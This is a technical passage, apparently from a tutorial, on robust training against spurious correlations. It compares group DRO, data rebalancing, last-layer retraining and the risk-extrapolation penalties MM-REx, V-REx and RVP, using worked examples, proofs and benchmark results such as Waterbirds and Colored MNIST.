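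The colour rule errs 100% of the time in its worst group, and the shape rule errs 25% of the time in every group, so group DRO selects shape. No rule can have a worst-group error below 25%, because among examples of the same colour, only shape helps predict the label. The test environment contains the same four groups as the training environments in different proportions, so the guarantee now covers it.

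Both calculations use the same data and algorithm and differ only in the grouping. If the groups are the environments, group DRO protects against a new mix of those environments. If the groups are combinations of label and spurious feature, it protects against any change in how often the two occur together, as long as the distribution of examples within each group is the same at test time as in training. The second grouping requires knowing in advance which feature is spurious.

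### Strong regularization and the Waterbirds results

Sagawa and colleagues grouped their data by label and spurious attribute. For one test they built Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the type of bird. There are 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. They trained a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and measured its test accuracy on average and in the worst of the four groups.

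| Training | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings, to convergence | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on weight size | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One epoch only | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Strong penalty and group adjustment | not run | 93.7% | not run | 90.5% |
| Best settings from a grid search | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |

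With default settings, both networks classified every training image correctly. A model with almost no loss on any example has almost no loss in any group, so it is close to optimal for both the average and the maximum, and group DRO can improve little. The errors appear only on new images, in groups whose training examples the network memorized without learning a general rule. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was still 17 points higher on Waterbirds, but on the CelebA portraits, where gender predicts hair colour, both methods reached 41.1%.

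Group DRO did much better once the network could no longer fit all the training images. Sagawa and colleagues raised the coefficient of the usual penalty on the squared size of the weights from 0.0001 to 1.0. ERM then fit the small groups poorly, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% even on the training images, while group DRO's was still 97.5%. Stopping after one epoch instead of 300 had a similar effect.

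Small groups still generalized worse than large ones. In the strongly penalized group DRO model, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant. At $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the added term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. At $C=4$, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

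These figures come from favourable conditions, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned on a validation set in which half of each kind of bird was shown on land and half on water. They caution that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is the kind most users have.

### Rebalancing the data and retraining the last layer

The Waterbirds results made group DRO the standard for comparison, but later work found that much simpler procedures come close to it. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. On Waterbirds, group DRO reached 87.1% worst-group accuracy, drawing batches with equal numbers from each group reached 87.6%, and cutting every group to the size of the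 smallest reached 89.1%, although this leaves only 224 images. These differences are within the error bars. ERM reached 85.5%, far above the 63.7% that Sagawa and colleagues had measured, probably because of the wider search over settings.

Across four datasets, group DRO averaged 80.5% and subsampling 78.8%. The gap comes from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" often signal a contradiction. Group DRO reached 78.0% on MultiNLI, where no other method exceeded 70%. Subsampling had the higher average on the other three datasets. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too crude when the spurious feature is rare. Only about 7% of the MultiNLI training pairs contain a negation word, and cutting every group to the size of the smallest discards more than 95% of the data.

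Subsampling was also about seven times faster per epoch and depended much less on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weakly regularized models, its worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. A result for linear models suggests why. If a linear classifier can separate the training data, unregularized logistic regression converges to the same boundary regardless of the positive weights on the examples, but removing examples can move the boundary. Subsampling takes so little compute that it is worth running alongside group DRO when group labels are available.

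Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is another method that takes little compute. It keeps a trained network's features and refits only the last layer, by logistic regression, on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network on Waterbirds with ERM and got 73.8% accuracy in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%. It had learned to recognize the birds, but its final layer gave too much weight to the background. They report that DFR matches or beats the best earlier methods on the usual benchmarks with a fraction of the computation.

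DFR cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues could read the harder feature from their networks unless the easy feature both matched the label in every training example and was much simpler than the hard one, as with a handwritten digit next to a photograph of a car or truck. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried DFR on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Some recent methods still rely on the idea that the features are often adequate and the decision rule is at fault, including *HSFM* (2026), which also freezes the feature extractor.

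### What the group labels cost

Environment labels often require no extra annotation, because a file usually records its hospital, camera or date. Groups defined by label and spurious attribute take more work. Someone has to name the attribute in advance and record its value for every training example, though the model does not need that value at test time. On MultiNLI, a search for four negation words is enough to record the attribute, whereas in photographs a person or another model has to label each background.

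Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. The resulting model had 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

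Several methods need fewer group labels than group DRO. According to *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), group DRO needs them for the training data, DFR and Just Train Twice (JTT) need them only for the validation data, and ERM needs none. JTT trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong. It averaged 74.1% in the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, only slightly above ERM at 73.5%.

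If the budget covers only some group labels, they should go to the validation set. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 10.4 for subsampling and 15.6 for ERM. Even a labeled validation set may not be enough if it has very few examples from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this made tuning unreliable when they compared methods on scarce and severely imbalanced data. Methods that use explanations of the model's predictions generally did better than group DRO and DFR. However, Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to an already biased model instead of training with it from the start, so their comparison does not show how well it works in normal use. They also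 tried to find the groups automatically by clustering these explanations, which worked poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance severe.

### Small divergence balls and the variance of the loss

When no groups are available, one can still guard against small changes in the weights of individual examples. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, show that this amounts to penalizing the spread of the loss. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the losses on $n$ training examples, with mean $\bar z$ and variance $s^2$. ERM gives each example the weight $1/n$. The robust version lets an adversary choose other weights $p_i$, non-negative and summing to one, within a ball of radius $\rho/n$ around the equal weights:

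$$\max_{p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(np_i-1)^2\le\rho.$$

The constraint limits the chi-square divergence, a measure of how far the new weights are from equal ones. Write $u_i=p_i-1/n$. Since the $u_i$ sum to zero, the weighted loss equals $\bar z+\sum_i u_i(z_i-\bar z)$. The constraint makes the length of the vector $u$ at most $\sqrt{2\rho}/n$, and the vector of deviations $z_i-\bar z$ has length $\sqrt{n}\,s$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their inner product is at most the product of these lengths, so the worst case is at most

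$$\bar z+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;s.$$

The adversary reaches this bound by making each $u_i$ proportional to $z_i-\bar z$, which moves weight from easy examples to hard ones, provided no weight becomes negative. Duchi and Namkoong prove that for bounded losses with some variance, the formula is exact with high probability once $n$ is large enough. The worst case over the ball is also easier to minimize, because it is convex in the model's parameters whenever the loss is, while the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation generally is not.

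For a fixed $\rho$, the ball shrinks as $n$ grows because it is meant to protect against sampling error. With $\rho=3$ and 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is multiplied by only 0.024. With enough data the method approaches ERM, but the difference between two hospitals does not shrink as each collects more patients.

Even a larger ball would favour the wrong rule in the two-bit example, because the variance is taken over single examples and most of it has nothing to do with the environments. Under 0-1 loss, a rule with error rate $r$ has a per-example variance of $r(1-r)$. When the two training environments are pooled equally, this variance is the average variance within the environments plus the variance between their two risks.

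| Rule | Mean error | Variance over examples | Part within environments | Part between environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.15 | 0.1275 | 0.1250 | 0.0025 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

The colour rule has the lower mean and the lower per-example variance, so it has the lower objective at every radius where the formula is exact. Its one weakness, the difference between its two training errors, accounts for about 2% of that variance. Penalizing the difference requires computing the variance over the environment risks. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, apply the same inequality to those $m$ risks and obtain a penalty on their standard deviation.

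## Penalizing differences in risk: MM-REx and V-REx

Risk extrapolation (REx) keeps group DRO's worst-case objective but allows negative weights on the risks, so the worst case can lie beyond the training environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, by Krueger and colleagues, presents two versions. Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) keeps the maximum over weights, while variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) replaces it with a penalty on the variance of the training risks. Under either objective, a model with a higher average loss can score better if its loss is more equal across environments.

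### From mixtures to extrapolated environments

Like group DRO, MM-REx takes the largest weighted sum of the training risks over weights that sum to one, but it lowers the bound on each weight from 0 to a constant $\lambda_{\min}$, which may be negative:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta)=\max_{\substack{\sum_e q_e=1\\ q_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_{e=1}^{m}q_e R_e(\theta).$$

The symbol $\lambda_{\min}$ is a bound on these weights and should not be confused with the penalty weight $\lambda$. To solve the maximization, number the environments so that environment 1 has the largest risk, and write $d_e=R_1-R_e$ for the amount by which each other risk falls short of it. Since the weights sum to one,

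$$\sum_e q_eR_e=R_1-\sum_{e\ge2}q_e d_e.$$

No $d_e$ is negative, so the sum is largest when every environment except the worst has the smallest weight allowed, $\lambda_{\min}$. The worst environment then has the weight $1-(m-1)\lambda_{\min}$. With three environments and $\lambda_{\min}=-1$, for example, the weights are 3, −1 and −1. Collecting terms gives the closed form

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta).$$

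At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ this is group DRO, and at $\lambda_{\min}=1/m$ it is the mean risk, which ERM minimizes. For negative $\lambda_{\min}$, with $\bar R$ for the mean of the training risks, the same expression equals

$$\max_e R_e+m\,|\lambda_{\min}|\,\big(\max_e R_e-\bar R\big).$$

The objective is therefore the worst training risk plus a multiple of the gap between that risk and the mean training risk, so it never falls below the worst training risk. With a negative weight, raising the loss in an easier environment lowers the objective, but only until that environment's risk reaches the worst one.

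### The risk plane and negative probabilities

Suppose inputs and labels take finitely many values. A distribution is then a list of probabilities, one for each pair $(x,y)$, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The risk of a fixed model is linear in these probabilities, so a weighted sum of its risks on several distributions is its risk on the same weighted sum of those distributions. Two training distributions span a line and three span a plane. The model's risk changes at a constant rate in any direction along that line or plane, and Krueger and colleagues call the graph of this risk the risk plane. If all the training risks are equal, the graph is level, and the model has the same risk at every point on the line or plane, however far from the training distributions.

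In the two-bit example, the environments lie on a line indexed by $\beta_e$. The colour rule's error equals $\beta_e$, so it has a slope of 1. It increases by 0.1 between the training environments and by 0.8 between $\beta_e=0.1$ and the test environment. The shape rule's error has a slope of 0. The variance of the training risks equals the squared slope times the variance of $\beta_e$, so penalizing the variance of the risks favours a slope closer to 0.

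Extrapolation can also produce combinations that are not valid probability distributions. Weights of −7 and 8 on the two training environments give the test environment, but swapping them gives $\beta_e=-0.6$, a negative probability that colour contradicts the label. MM-REx with $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ allows both weightings. Krueger and colleagues give an example with two binary inputs and four training environments. The first input equals 1 with probability 0.4 or 0.6, the second with probability 0.1 or 0.9, and the environments cover all four combinations. At $\lambda_{\min}=-1/2$, one extreme point of the extrapolated set has weight 2.5 on the environment (0.6, 0.9) and −0.5 on each of the others. The probability of equalling 1 is then 0.8 for the first input but 1.7 for the second, which is impossible.

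So MM-REx may guard against cases that cannot occur. The extrapolated set also extends only in directions in which the training environments already differ, so no choice of $\lambda_{\min}$ makes it cover a new kind of variation at test time.

Negative weights also make the optimization harder. For a linear model with squared loss, each risk is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the coefficients. With weights of 1.5 and −0.5, the weighted sum for a single coefficient curves downwards if the average squared input is more than three times as large in the environment with the negative weight. Group DRO's convergence guarantee relies on convexity, so it no longer applies. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, recover a guarantee for linear models with the same objective. They assume that environments differ through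 perturbations added to the inputs, and that these perturbations vary enough to single out the causal model. Under these conditions every stationary point is a global optimum, so gradient descent can find it, but no such result covers neural networks.

### V-REx and its computation

Krueger and colleagues found a penalty on the variance of the risks simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx. With the mean risk as the main term, the V-REx objective is

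$$R_{\text{V-REx}}(\theta)=\bar R(\theta)+\lambda\,\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big(R_e(\theta)-\bar R(\theta)\big)^2.$$

The original formula has the sum of the risks instead of their mean and writes the weight as $\beta$. The two agree if $\lambda=\beta/m$, so anyone who copies a weight from that version should divide it by the number of environments. One training run looks like this:

```
repeat for each training step:
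    for each environment e = 1, ..., m:
        draw a batch (x, y) from environment e
        risk[e] = average of loss(f(x), y) over the batch
    mean_risk = average of risk[1], ..., risk[m]
    penalty   = average over e of (risk[e] - mean_risk)^2
    objective = mean_risk + lambda * penalty
    take one gradient step on objective
```

The computation costs almost nothing beyond ERM on the same batches, because the penalty depends only on the $m$ average losses. Its gradient shows how V-REx differs from ERM:

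$$\nabla R_{\text{V-REx}}=\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}\big[1+2\lambda(R_e-\bar R)\big]\nabla R_e.$$

The weight on each environment's gradient grows with that environment's risk. If the risk is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ below the mean, the weight is negative, and the environment's term in the update pushes its loss up.

Small batches distort the penalty because the batch risks differ by chance even when the true risks are equal. In the two-bit example under 0-1 loss, with $n$ examples per environment, sampling noise adds an average of $0.094/n$ to the shape rule's penalty and $0.0625/n$ to the colour rule's. The shape rule's addition is larger because it makes more errors. The colour rule's true penalty is only 0.0025, so with 12 or fewer examples per environment the shape rule has the higher expected penalty, and no value of $\lambda$ gives it the lower expected objective. At $n=32$ the colour rule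 has the higher expected penalty, but by 0.0015 instead of 0.0025. With several hundred examples per environment, the distortion is small.

The effect of $\lambda$ in V-REx also depends on the scale of the loss. Doubling the loss doubles the mean and quadruples the variance, so $\lambda$ has to be halved to keep the same tradeoff. MM-REx doesn't need this adjustment because both of its terms are in the units of the loss.

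### Absolute and squared differences

Both objectives force the training risks to be equal as their penalties grow. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference between any two training risks. The worst risk exceeds the mean by at least $\varepsilon/m$, so the MM-REx objective is at least $\max_eR_e+|\lambda_{\min}|\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon>0$, this grows without bound as $\lambda_{\min}\to-\infty$. The variance is at least $\varepsilon^2/(2m)$, so the V-REx objective also grows without bound as $\lambda\to\infty$. Any model with unequal risks therefore eventually has a higher objective than a model with equal, finite risks. Among models with equal risks, the one with the lowest risk has the lowest objective.

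Equal risks across environments help only when the risks are also low. A classifier that always gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a log loss of 0.69 in every environment. Xie and colleagues tested equality without minimization on Colored MNIST by training networks so that both training risks approached the same preset value. The networks reached almost the same accuracy whether or not the digits carried any information about the label, which means that they ignored shape. Some followed colour and others predicted the opposite of colour.

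With two environments, the objectives differ only in how they measure the gap:

$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}=\bar R+\big(\tfrac12-\lambda_{\min}\big)\,|R_1-R_2|,\qquad R_{\text{V-REx}}=\bar R+\frac{\lambda}{4}(R_1-R_2)^2.$$

The gradient fields of MM-REx and V-REx can be compared on a plot with $R_1$ and $R_2$ as axes, where equal risks lie on the diagonal. With $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the MM-REx gradient has weight 1.5 on the larger risk and −0.5 on the smaller one, whatever the size of the gap between them. The weights swap abruptly at the diagonal, so gradient steps can zigzag across it. With $\lambda=20$, V-REx has the same weights when the gap is 0.1, but they become 1 and 0 at a gap of 0.05, and 0.5 each at the diagonal. As the gap narrows, the direction of descent turns smoothly towards lower risk in both environments. Krueger and colleagues suggest this may explain why V-REx trained more stably.

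Because the V-REx penalty is smooth, its gradient shrinks as the difference in risk shrinks. V-REx therefore usually leaves a small difference at any finite $\lambda$, whereas an absolute penalty can remove it completely at a finite weight.

### The two-bit example under both penalties

Three rules matter here: follow the colour bit, follow the shape bit, and predict +1 only if both bits are +1. All three agree when the bits agree. When the bits disagree, the third rule predicts −1, which matches the shape bit in half the cases and the colour bit in the other half, so its error rate is halfway between those of the other two.

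| Rule | Error, β = 0.1 | Error, β = 0.2 | Mean | Variance | Test error, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| +1 only if both bits are +1 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.000625 | 0.575 |
| Shape | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The V-REx objectives are $0.15+0.0025\lambda$ for colour, $0.20+0.000625\lambda$ for the mixed rule and $0.25$ for shape. V-REx thus selects colour up to $\lambda=0.05/0.001875\approx26.7$, the mixed rule from there to $\lambda=0.05/0.000625=80$, and shape beyond that. With the sum of the risks, as in the original formula, the thresholds are about 53 and 160. The weights have to be this large because the penalty squares a difference of only a few percentage points. Two bits allow 16 deterministic rules. Of the 13 not in the table, only "+1 if either bit is +1" is ever among the best, because it has the same errors as the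 mixed rule.

For MM-REx, the objectives are $0.20-0.1\lambda_{\min}$ for colour, $0.225-0.05\lambda_{\min}$ for the mixed rule and $0.25$ for shape. All three equal 0.25 at $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$. Colour has the lowest objective above this value and shape has the lowest below it, so the mixed rule is never the sole optimum. At $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$, the weights 1.5 and −0.5 extrapolate the colour bit's error rate to $1.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.1=0.25$, which matches the shape bit's. MM-REx therefore selects shape once colour's extrapolated error rate exceeds 0.25, far below its error rate of 0.9 in the test environment.

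A rule that follows shape with probability $t$ and colour otherwise illustrates how a neural network can change its behaviour gradually. Its mean training error is $0.15+0.1t$ and its variance is $0.0025(1-t)^2$. For $\lambda$ above 20, the V-REx objective is smallest at $t=1-20/\lambda$, so the rule never follows shape alone. The test error is $0.25+13/\lambda$, or 0.38 at $\lambda=100$ and 0.26 at $\lambda=1{,}000$. Under MM-REx, the best $t$ still jumps from 0 to 1 at $\lambda_{\min}=-0.5$.

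Predicting from shape gives a higher error than predicting from colour in both training environments, and this is worthwhile only because the test environment differs from them. The same objectives appear in work on fairness, where equal risk across groups of people is one proposed criterion. Krueger and colleagues point out that in 2019 Williamson and Menon proposed the absolute difference between two groups' risks as a measure of unfairness, which matches MM-REx with two environments. There, equal risk is itself the goal, and a rule that raises one group's error from 0.10 to 0.25 and the other's from 0.20 to 0.25 would be hard to defend.

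### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems on when a model with equal risks must use the causes of the label $Y$. In both, a predictor satisfies REx if its risk is exactly the same in every environment and no other predictor with this property has a lower risk. Both assume that the inputs include all direct causes of $Y$, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that the mechanism producing $Y$ stays fixed.

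Theorem 1 assumes that every variable is a linear function of its causes plus independent, normally distributed noise, and that the loss is the squared error. It also assumes that, for each input variable, the environments include three interventions that set it to different constants. A linear predictor that satisfies REx then has exactly the causal coefficients, which are zero for every input that is not a direct cause of the target.

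The proof supposes that some coefficients are wrong. Let $\alpha_i$ be the error in the coefficient of $X_i$. Among the variables with $\alpha_i\neq0$, choose one, $X_j$, that does not influence any of the others. When an intervention sets $X_j$ to the constant $x$, the prediction error is $\alpha_jx+S$, where $S$ collects the noise in $Y$ and the contributions of the other wrong coefficients. The choice of $X_j$ ensures that $S$ does not depend on $x$. The risk is therefore

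$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_jx+S)^2\big]=\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\,\mathbb{E}[S]\,x+\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

This is a quadratic function of $x$, so it takes any given value at no more than two points. Two interventions could have equal risks by coincidence, on either side of the minimum, but three cannot. So $\alpha_j$ must be zero, which contradicts the choice of $X_j$.

For 20 inputs the theorem asks for 60 environments, each with one variable held at a constant. A laboratory might arrange this, but a collection of hospitals will not supply it. The theorem also assumes exact risks, with no sampling error. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, weaken the requirement on the interventions. They need only that a system of quadratic equations, built from the covariances in each environment, has no solution other than zero. Two environments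 can be enough, as a model with one cause and one effect shows:

$$Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2.$$

If $X_1$, $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are independent with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ has the risk

$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

Suppose $\sigma_1^2=1$ and $\sigma_Y^2=2$ in both environments, while $\sigma_2^2$ is 0.5 in one and 1.5 in the other. ERM gives $a=1/3$ and $b=2/3$, with risks of 0.44 and 0.89. Equal risks require $b=0$, and the lowest risk is then 2 in both environments, at $a=1$, which is the causal predictor. ERM has a lower risk than the causal predictor until $\sigma_2^2$ exceeds 4, and at $\sigma_2^2=10$ its risk is 4.67. These results depend on which variance differs between environments. If only $\sigma_1^2$ varies, any predictor with $a+b=1$ has equal risks, and the best of them is the ERM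 solution, which still uses the effect $X_2$. If $\sigma_Y^2$ varies, the causal predictor has unequal risks.

Wang and colleagues likewise show that two environments can identify the causal model for any number of inputs, if the environments perturb the inputs suitably. Without such variation, more environments may be necessary. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a setting where the environments differ only in the means of the spurious features, and there are no more environments than spurious features. Some predictor that uses the spurious features then has the same risk in every environment, and this risk is lower than the best invariant predictor's. Its variance penalty is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ can remove the spurious features.

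Theorem 2 allows any causal model, not just linear ones, but it assumes that the environments include every possible intervention on the inputs. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize the expected loss. The label must also be equally hard to predict at every input, a condition Krueger and colleagues call homoskedasticity. Under these assumptions, a predictor that satisfies REx outputs the true distribution of $Y$ given its causes.

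The first step of the proof is that the causal predictor has the same risk in every environment. Its expected loss at a given input does not depend on the environment, and by homoskedasticity it does not depend on the input either. Any other predictor differs from the causal one at some input $x$. One environment sets the input to $x$ in every example, and there the other predictor has a higher risk than the causal one because the loss is strictly proper. If the other predictor's risks are all equal, they are therefore all higher than the causal predictor's.

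Krueger and colleagues say that Theorem 2 is only meant to give insight, since nobody can collect data from infinitely many environments. Homoskedasticity is also a strong assumption for real data. For example, even the causal predictor will have a higher risk at a hospital with more ambiguous X-rays. The two-bit example satisfies this assumption because the shape bit is wrong 25% of the time whatever its value.

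### Colored MNIST

For the first test, Krueger and colleagues kept the training settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had used for IRM and changed only the penalty. They included group DRO and ERM for comparison.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |

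Both versions of REx come close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale images. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned on the test set to get these results, which therefore show that a penalty on risks can remove the colour shortcut, but not that a user without test data would find the right settings. The results also don't establish that V-REx is better than IRM, because the difference between them is 1.8 points and the reported uncertainty is 2.5 points for IRM and 0.9 for V-REx.

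In their experiments, the weight $\beta=100$, or $\lambda=50$ with the mean risk, gave the lowest worst-case risk in the two training environments, so group DRO would select this solution. Larger weights raised the training risks but made performance more consistent across colour error rates, in line with the two-bit calculation.

Eastwood and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different network and five penalty weights for each method. V-REx reached 55.2% test accuracy from a random start and 71.6% when training began with plain ERM. IRM's accuracy rose from 52.5% to 69.7% with the same change. The penalty therefore works much better once the network has learned some useful features, so its timing is important.

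### Risk Variance Penalization

V-REx is not the exact solution of a worst-case problem, although MM-REx, from which it comes, is. Xie and colleagues close this gap by replacing the variance with the standard deviation. Their method, Risk Variance Penalization (RVP), minimizes

$$\bar R+\lambda\,s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^{m}(R_e-\bar R)^2}.$$

This is the largest weighted sum of the risks over all weights that sum to one and lie within a fixed distance of equal weights. It follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as did the bound for single examples in older methods related to group DRO. Here the weights may be negative, so the bound is exact at any distance.

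With two environments, $s$ is half the gap between the risks, and RVP with $\lambda=1-2\lambda_{\min}$ is the same as MM-REx. With more environments, the two can rank models differently. MM-REx equals $\bar R+(1-m\lambda_{\min})(\max_eR_e-\bar R)$, and the distance from the mean to the largest risk can be anywhere between $s/\sqrt{m-1}$ and $s\sqrt{m-1}$. The risks (0.1, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.4) have the same standard deviation, 0.14, but the largest risk is 0.2 above the mean in the first set and 0.1 above it in the second. MM-REx therefore penalizes the first set, with one unusually hard environment, twice as much as the second, with one unusually easy environment, while RVP and V-REx penalize both equally. With more than two environments, the RVP weight that matches MM-REx depends on the model, as the bounds of Xie and colleagues show, although they describe the two methods as equivalent.

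Xie and colleagues also give a rule for choosing $\lambda$. They treat the training environments as random draws from a wider population of environments. For a fixed model and many environments, the central limit theorem implies that $\bar R+\lambda s$ exceeds the average risk over the population with probability $\Phi(\sqrt m\,\lambda)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a confidence level of $1-\gamma$, this gives

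$$\lambda=\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma)}{\sqrt m}.$$

With three training environments and 97.5% confidence, $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt3\approx1.13$. The rule needs no test data, but three environments are too few for the central limit theorem to be reliable, and the model is chosen using the same risks rather than fixed in advance. The rule also bounds the average risk over environments, not the risk in a single new one. If risks were normally distributed across environments, the 97.5% quantile for a new environment would be about $\bar R+1.96s$, regardless of the number of training environments. Eastwood and colleagues minimize such a quantile directly.

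In the two-bit example, the test environment is unlike the training ones. The RVP objective is $0.15+0.05\lambda$ for colour and 0.25 for shape, so shape has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ exceeds 2. For two environments the rule gives $\lambda = 1.96/\sqrt2\approx1.39$, so RVP selects colour. A weight of 2 would correspond to a confidence level of 99.8%.

On image data with several visual styles or sources, the rule gave small gains at best. Xie and colleagues trained on three of the four domains of PACS and recorded the lowest accuracy on any of the four. Averaged over the choice of left-out domain, this worst-domain accuracy was 86.2% for ERM, 86.7% for group DRO and 87.0% for RVP, with a standard deviation between repetitions of 0.6 to 3.3 points. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, the averages were 72.9%, 72.6% and 73.1%, in the same order. All these figures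 are the best accuracy reached at any point in training, so they too depend on test data.

On PACS with sketches as the left-out domain, a penalty weight of 100 reduced accuracy from 81.1% for ERM to 77.7% for V-REx, 77.0% for RVP and 61.3% for IRM. Xie and colleagues nevertheless found that RVP, V-REx and IRM could learn digit shape on Colored MNIST, where ERM and group DRO did not. A penalty weight that removes a strong shortcut in one dataset can therefore be far too strong for another.

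## When equal risks help and when they mislead

V-REx penalizes differences in risk between training environments, whatever their cause. Risks can differ because the model relies on a spurious feature, or because it predicts poorly on inputs that are rare in one environment and common in another. Closing such a gap can improve predictions in other environments. But risks can also differ because one environment has noisier labels, and closing that gap usually makes predictions worse where the labels are cleaner.

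### Covariate shift when a model cannot fit every input

IRM has nothing to remove under pure covariate shift, whereas V-REx still reacts to unequal risks. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* illustrates the benefit with two kinds of input, costly and cheap. The model cannot tell them apart and can only choose the probability $p$ of answering "cheap". A share $q$ of the inputs is costly, missing a costly input incurs a loss of $v$, and a false alarm on a cheap one incurs a loss of $u$. The risk is

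$$R_q(p)=(1-p)(1-q)\,u+p\,q\,v.$$

Environments differ only in $q$. At $p=u/(u+v)$, the risk is $uv/(u+v)$ for every $q$. For any other $p$, the risk rises or falls steadily with $q$ and exceeds $uv/(u+v)$ at one end of the range. The $p$ that equalizes the risks is therefore the minimax choice, and two environments with different values of $q$ are enough to find it.

Suppose $u=1$, $v=9$, and 2% of the inputs are costly in one training environment and 6% in the other. ERM and group DRO both learn to always answer "cheap", with risks of 0.18 and 0.54. Equalizing the risks requires $p=0.1$, the minimax rule, which has a risk of 0.9 in every environment. V-REx approaches this rule as $\lambda$ grows, with $p=0.1+7.5/\lambda$ once $\lambda$ exceeds 8.3. If half the inputs in a new environment are costly, ERM's rule has a risk of 4.5. If fewer than 10% are, its risk is lower than the minimax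 rule's, so the benefit of equalizing risks depends on how far $q$ will move.

In another example from the appendix, covariate and concept shift occur together. The input $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 and the label is 0 or 1. In the second environment, some probability moves from label 0 to label 1 at $X=2$. A model's risk then stays the same only if its loss at $X=2$ is equal for both labels, which means predicting one half. In the third environment, $X=0$ is twice as common and $X=1$ correspondingly rarer, but $P(Y\mid X)$ is unchanged. The risk then stays the same only if the average loss at $X=0$ equals that at $X=1$. IRM would also predict one half at $X=2$, but it would divide the model's capacity between the other two inputs according to their frequency.

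Requiring equal losses at $X=0$ and $X=1$ makes sense if the model underfits one of them, but not if one is harder to predict. Suppose the lowest possible error is 10% at $X=0$ and 30% at $X=1$, and $X=0$ makes up 50% of one environment and 70% of the other. The best model has risks of 0.20 and 0.16. Equal risks require a 30% error at both inputs. The equal-risk model is therefore worse in every environment where $X=0$ occurs, and its worst-case risk over all mixtures of the two inputs is still 0.30, the same as the best model's. V-REx starts to move towards the equal-risk model when $\lambda$ exceeds 150.

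### Colored MNIST with covariate shift

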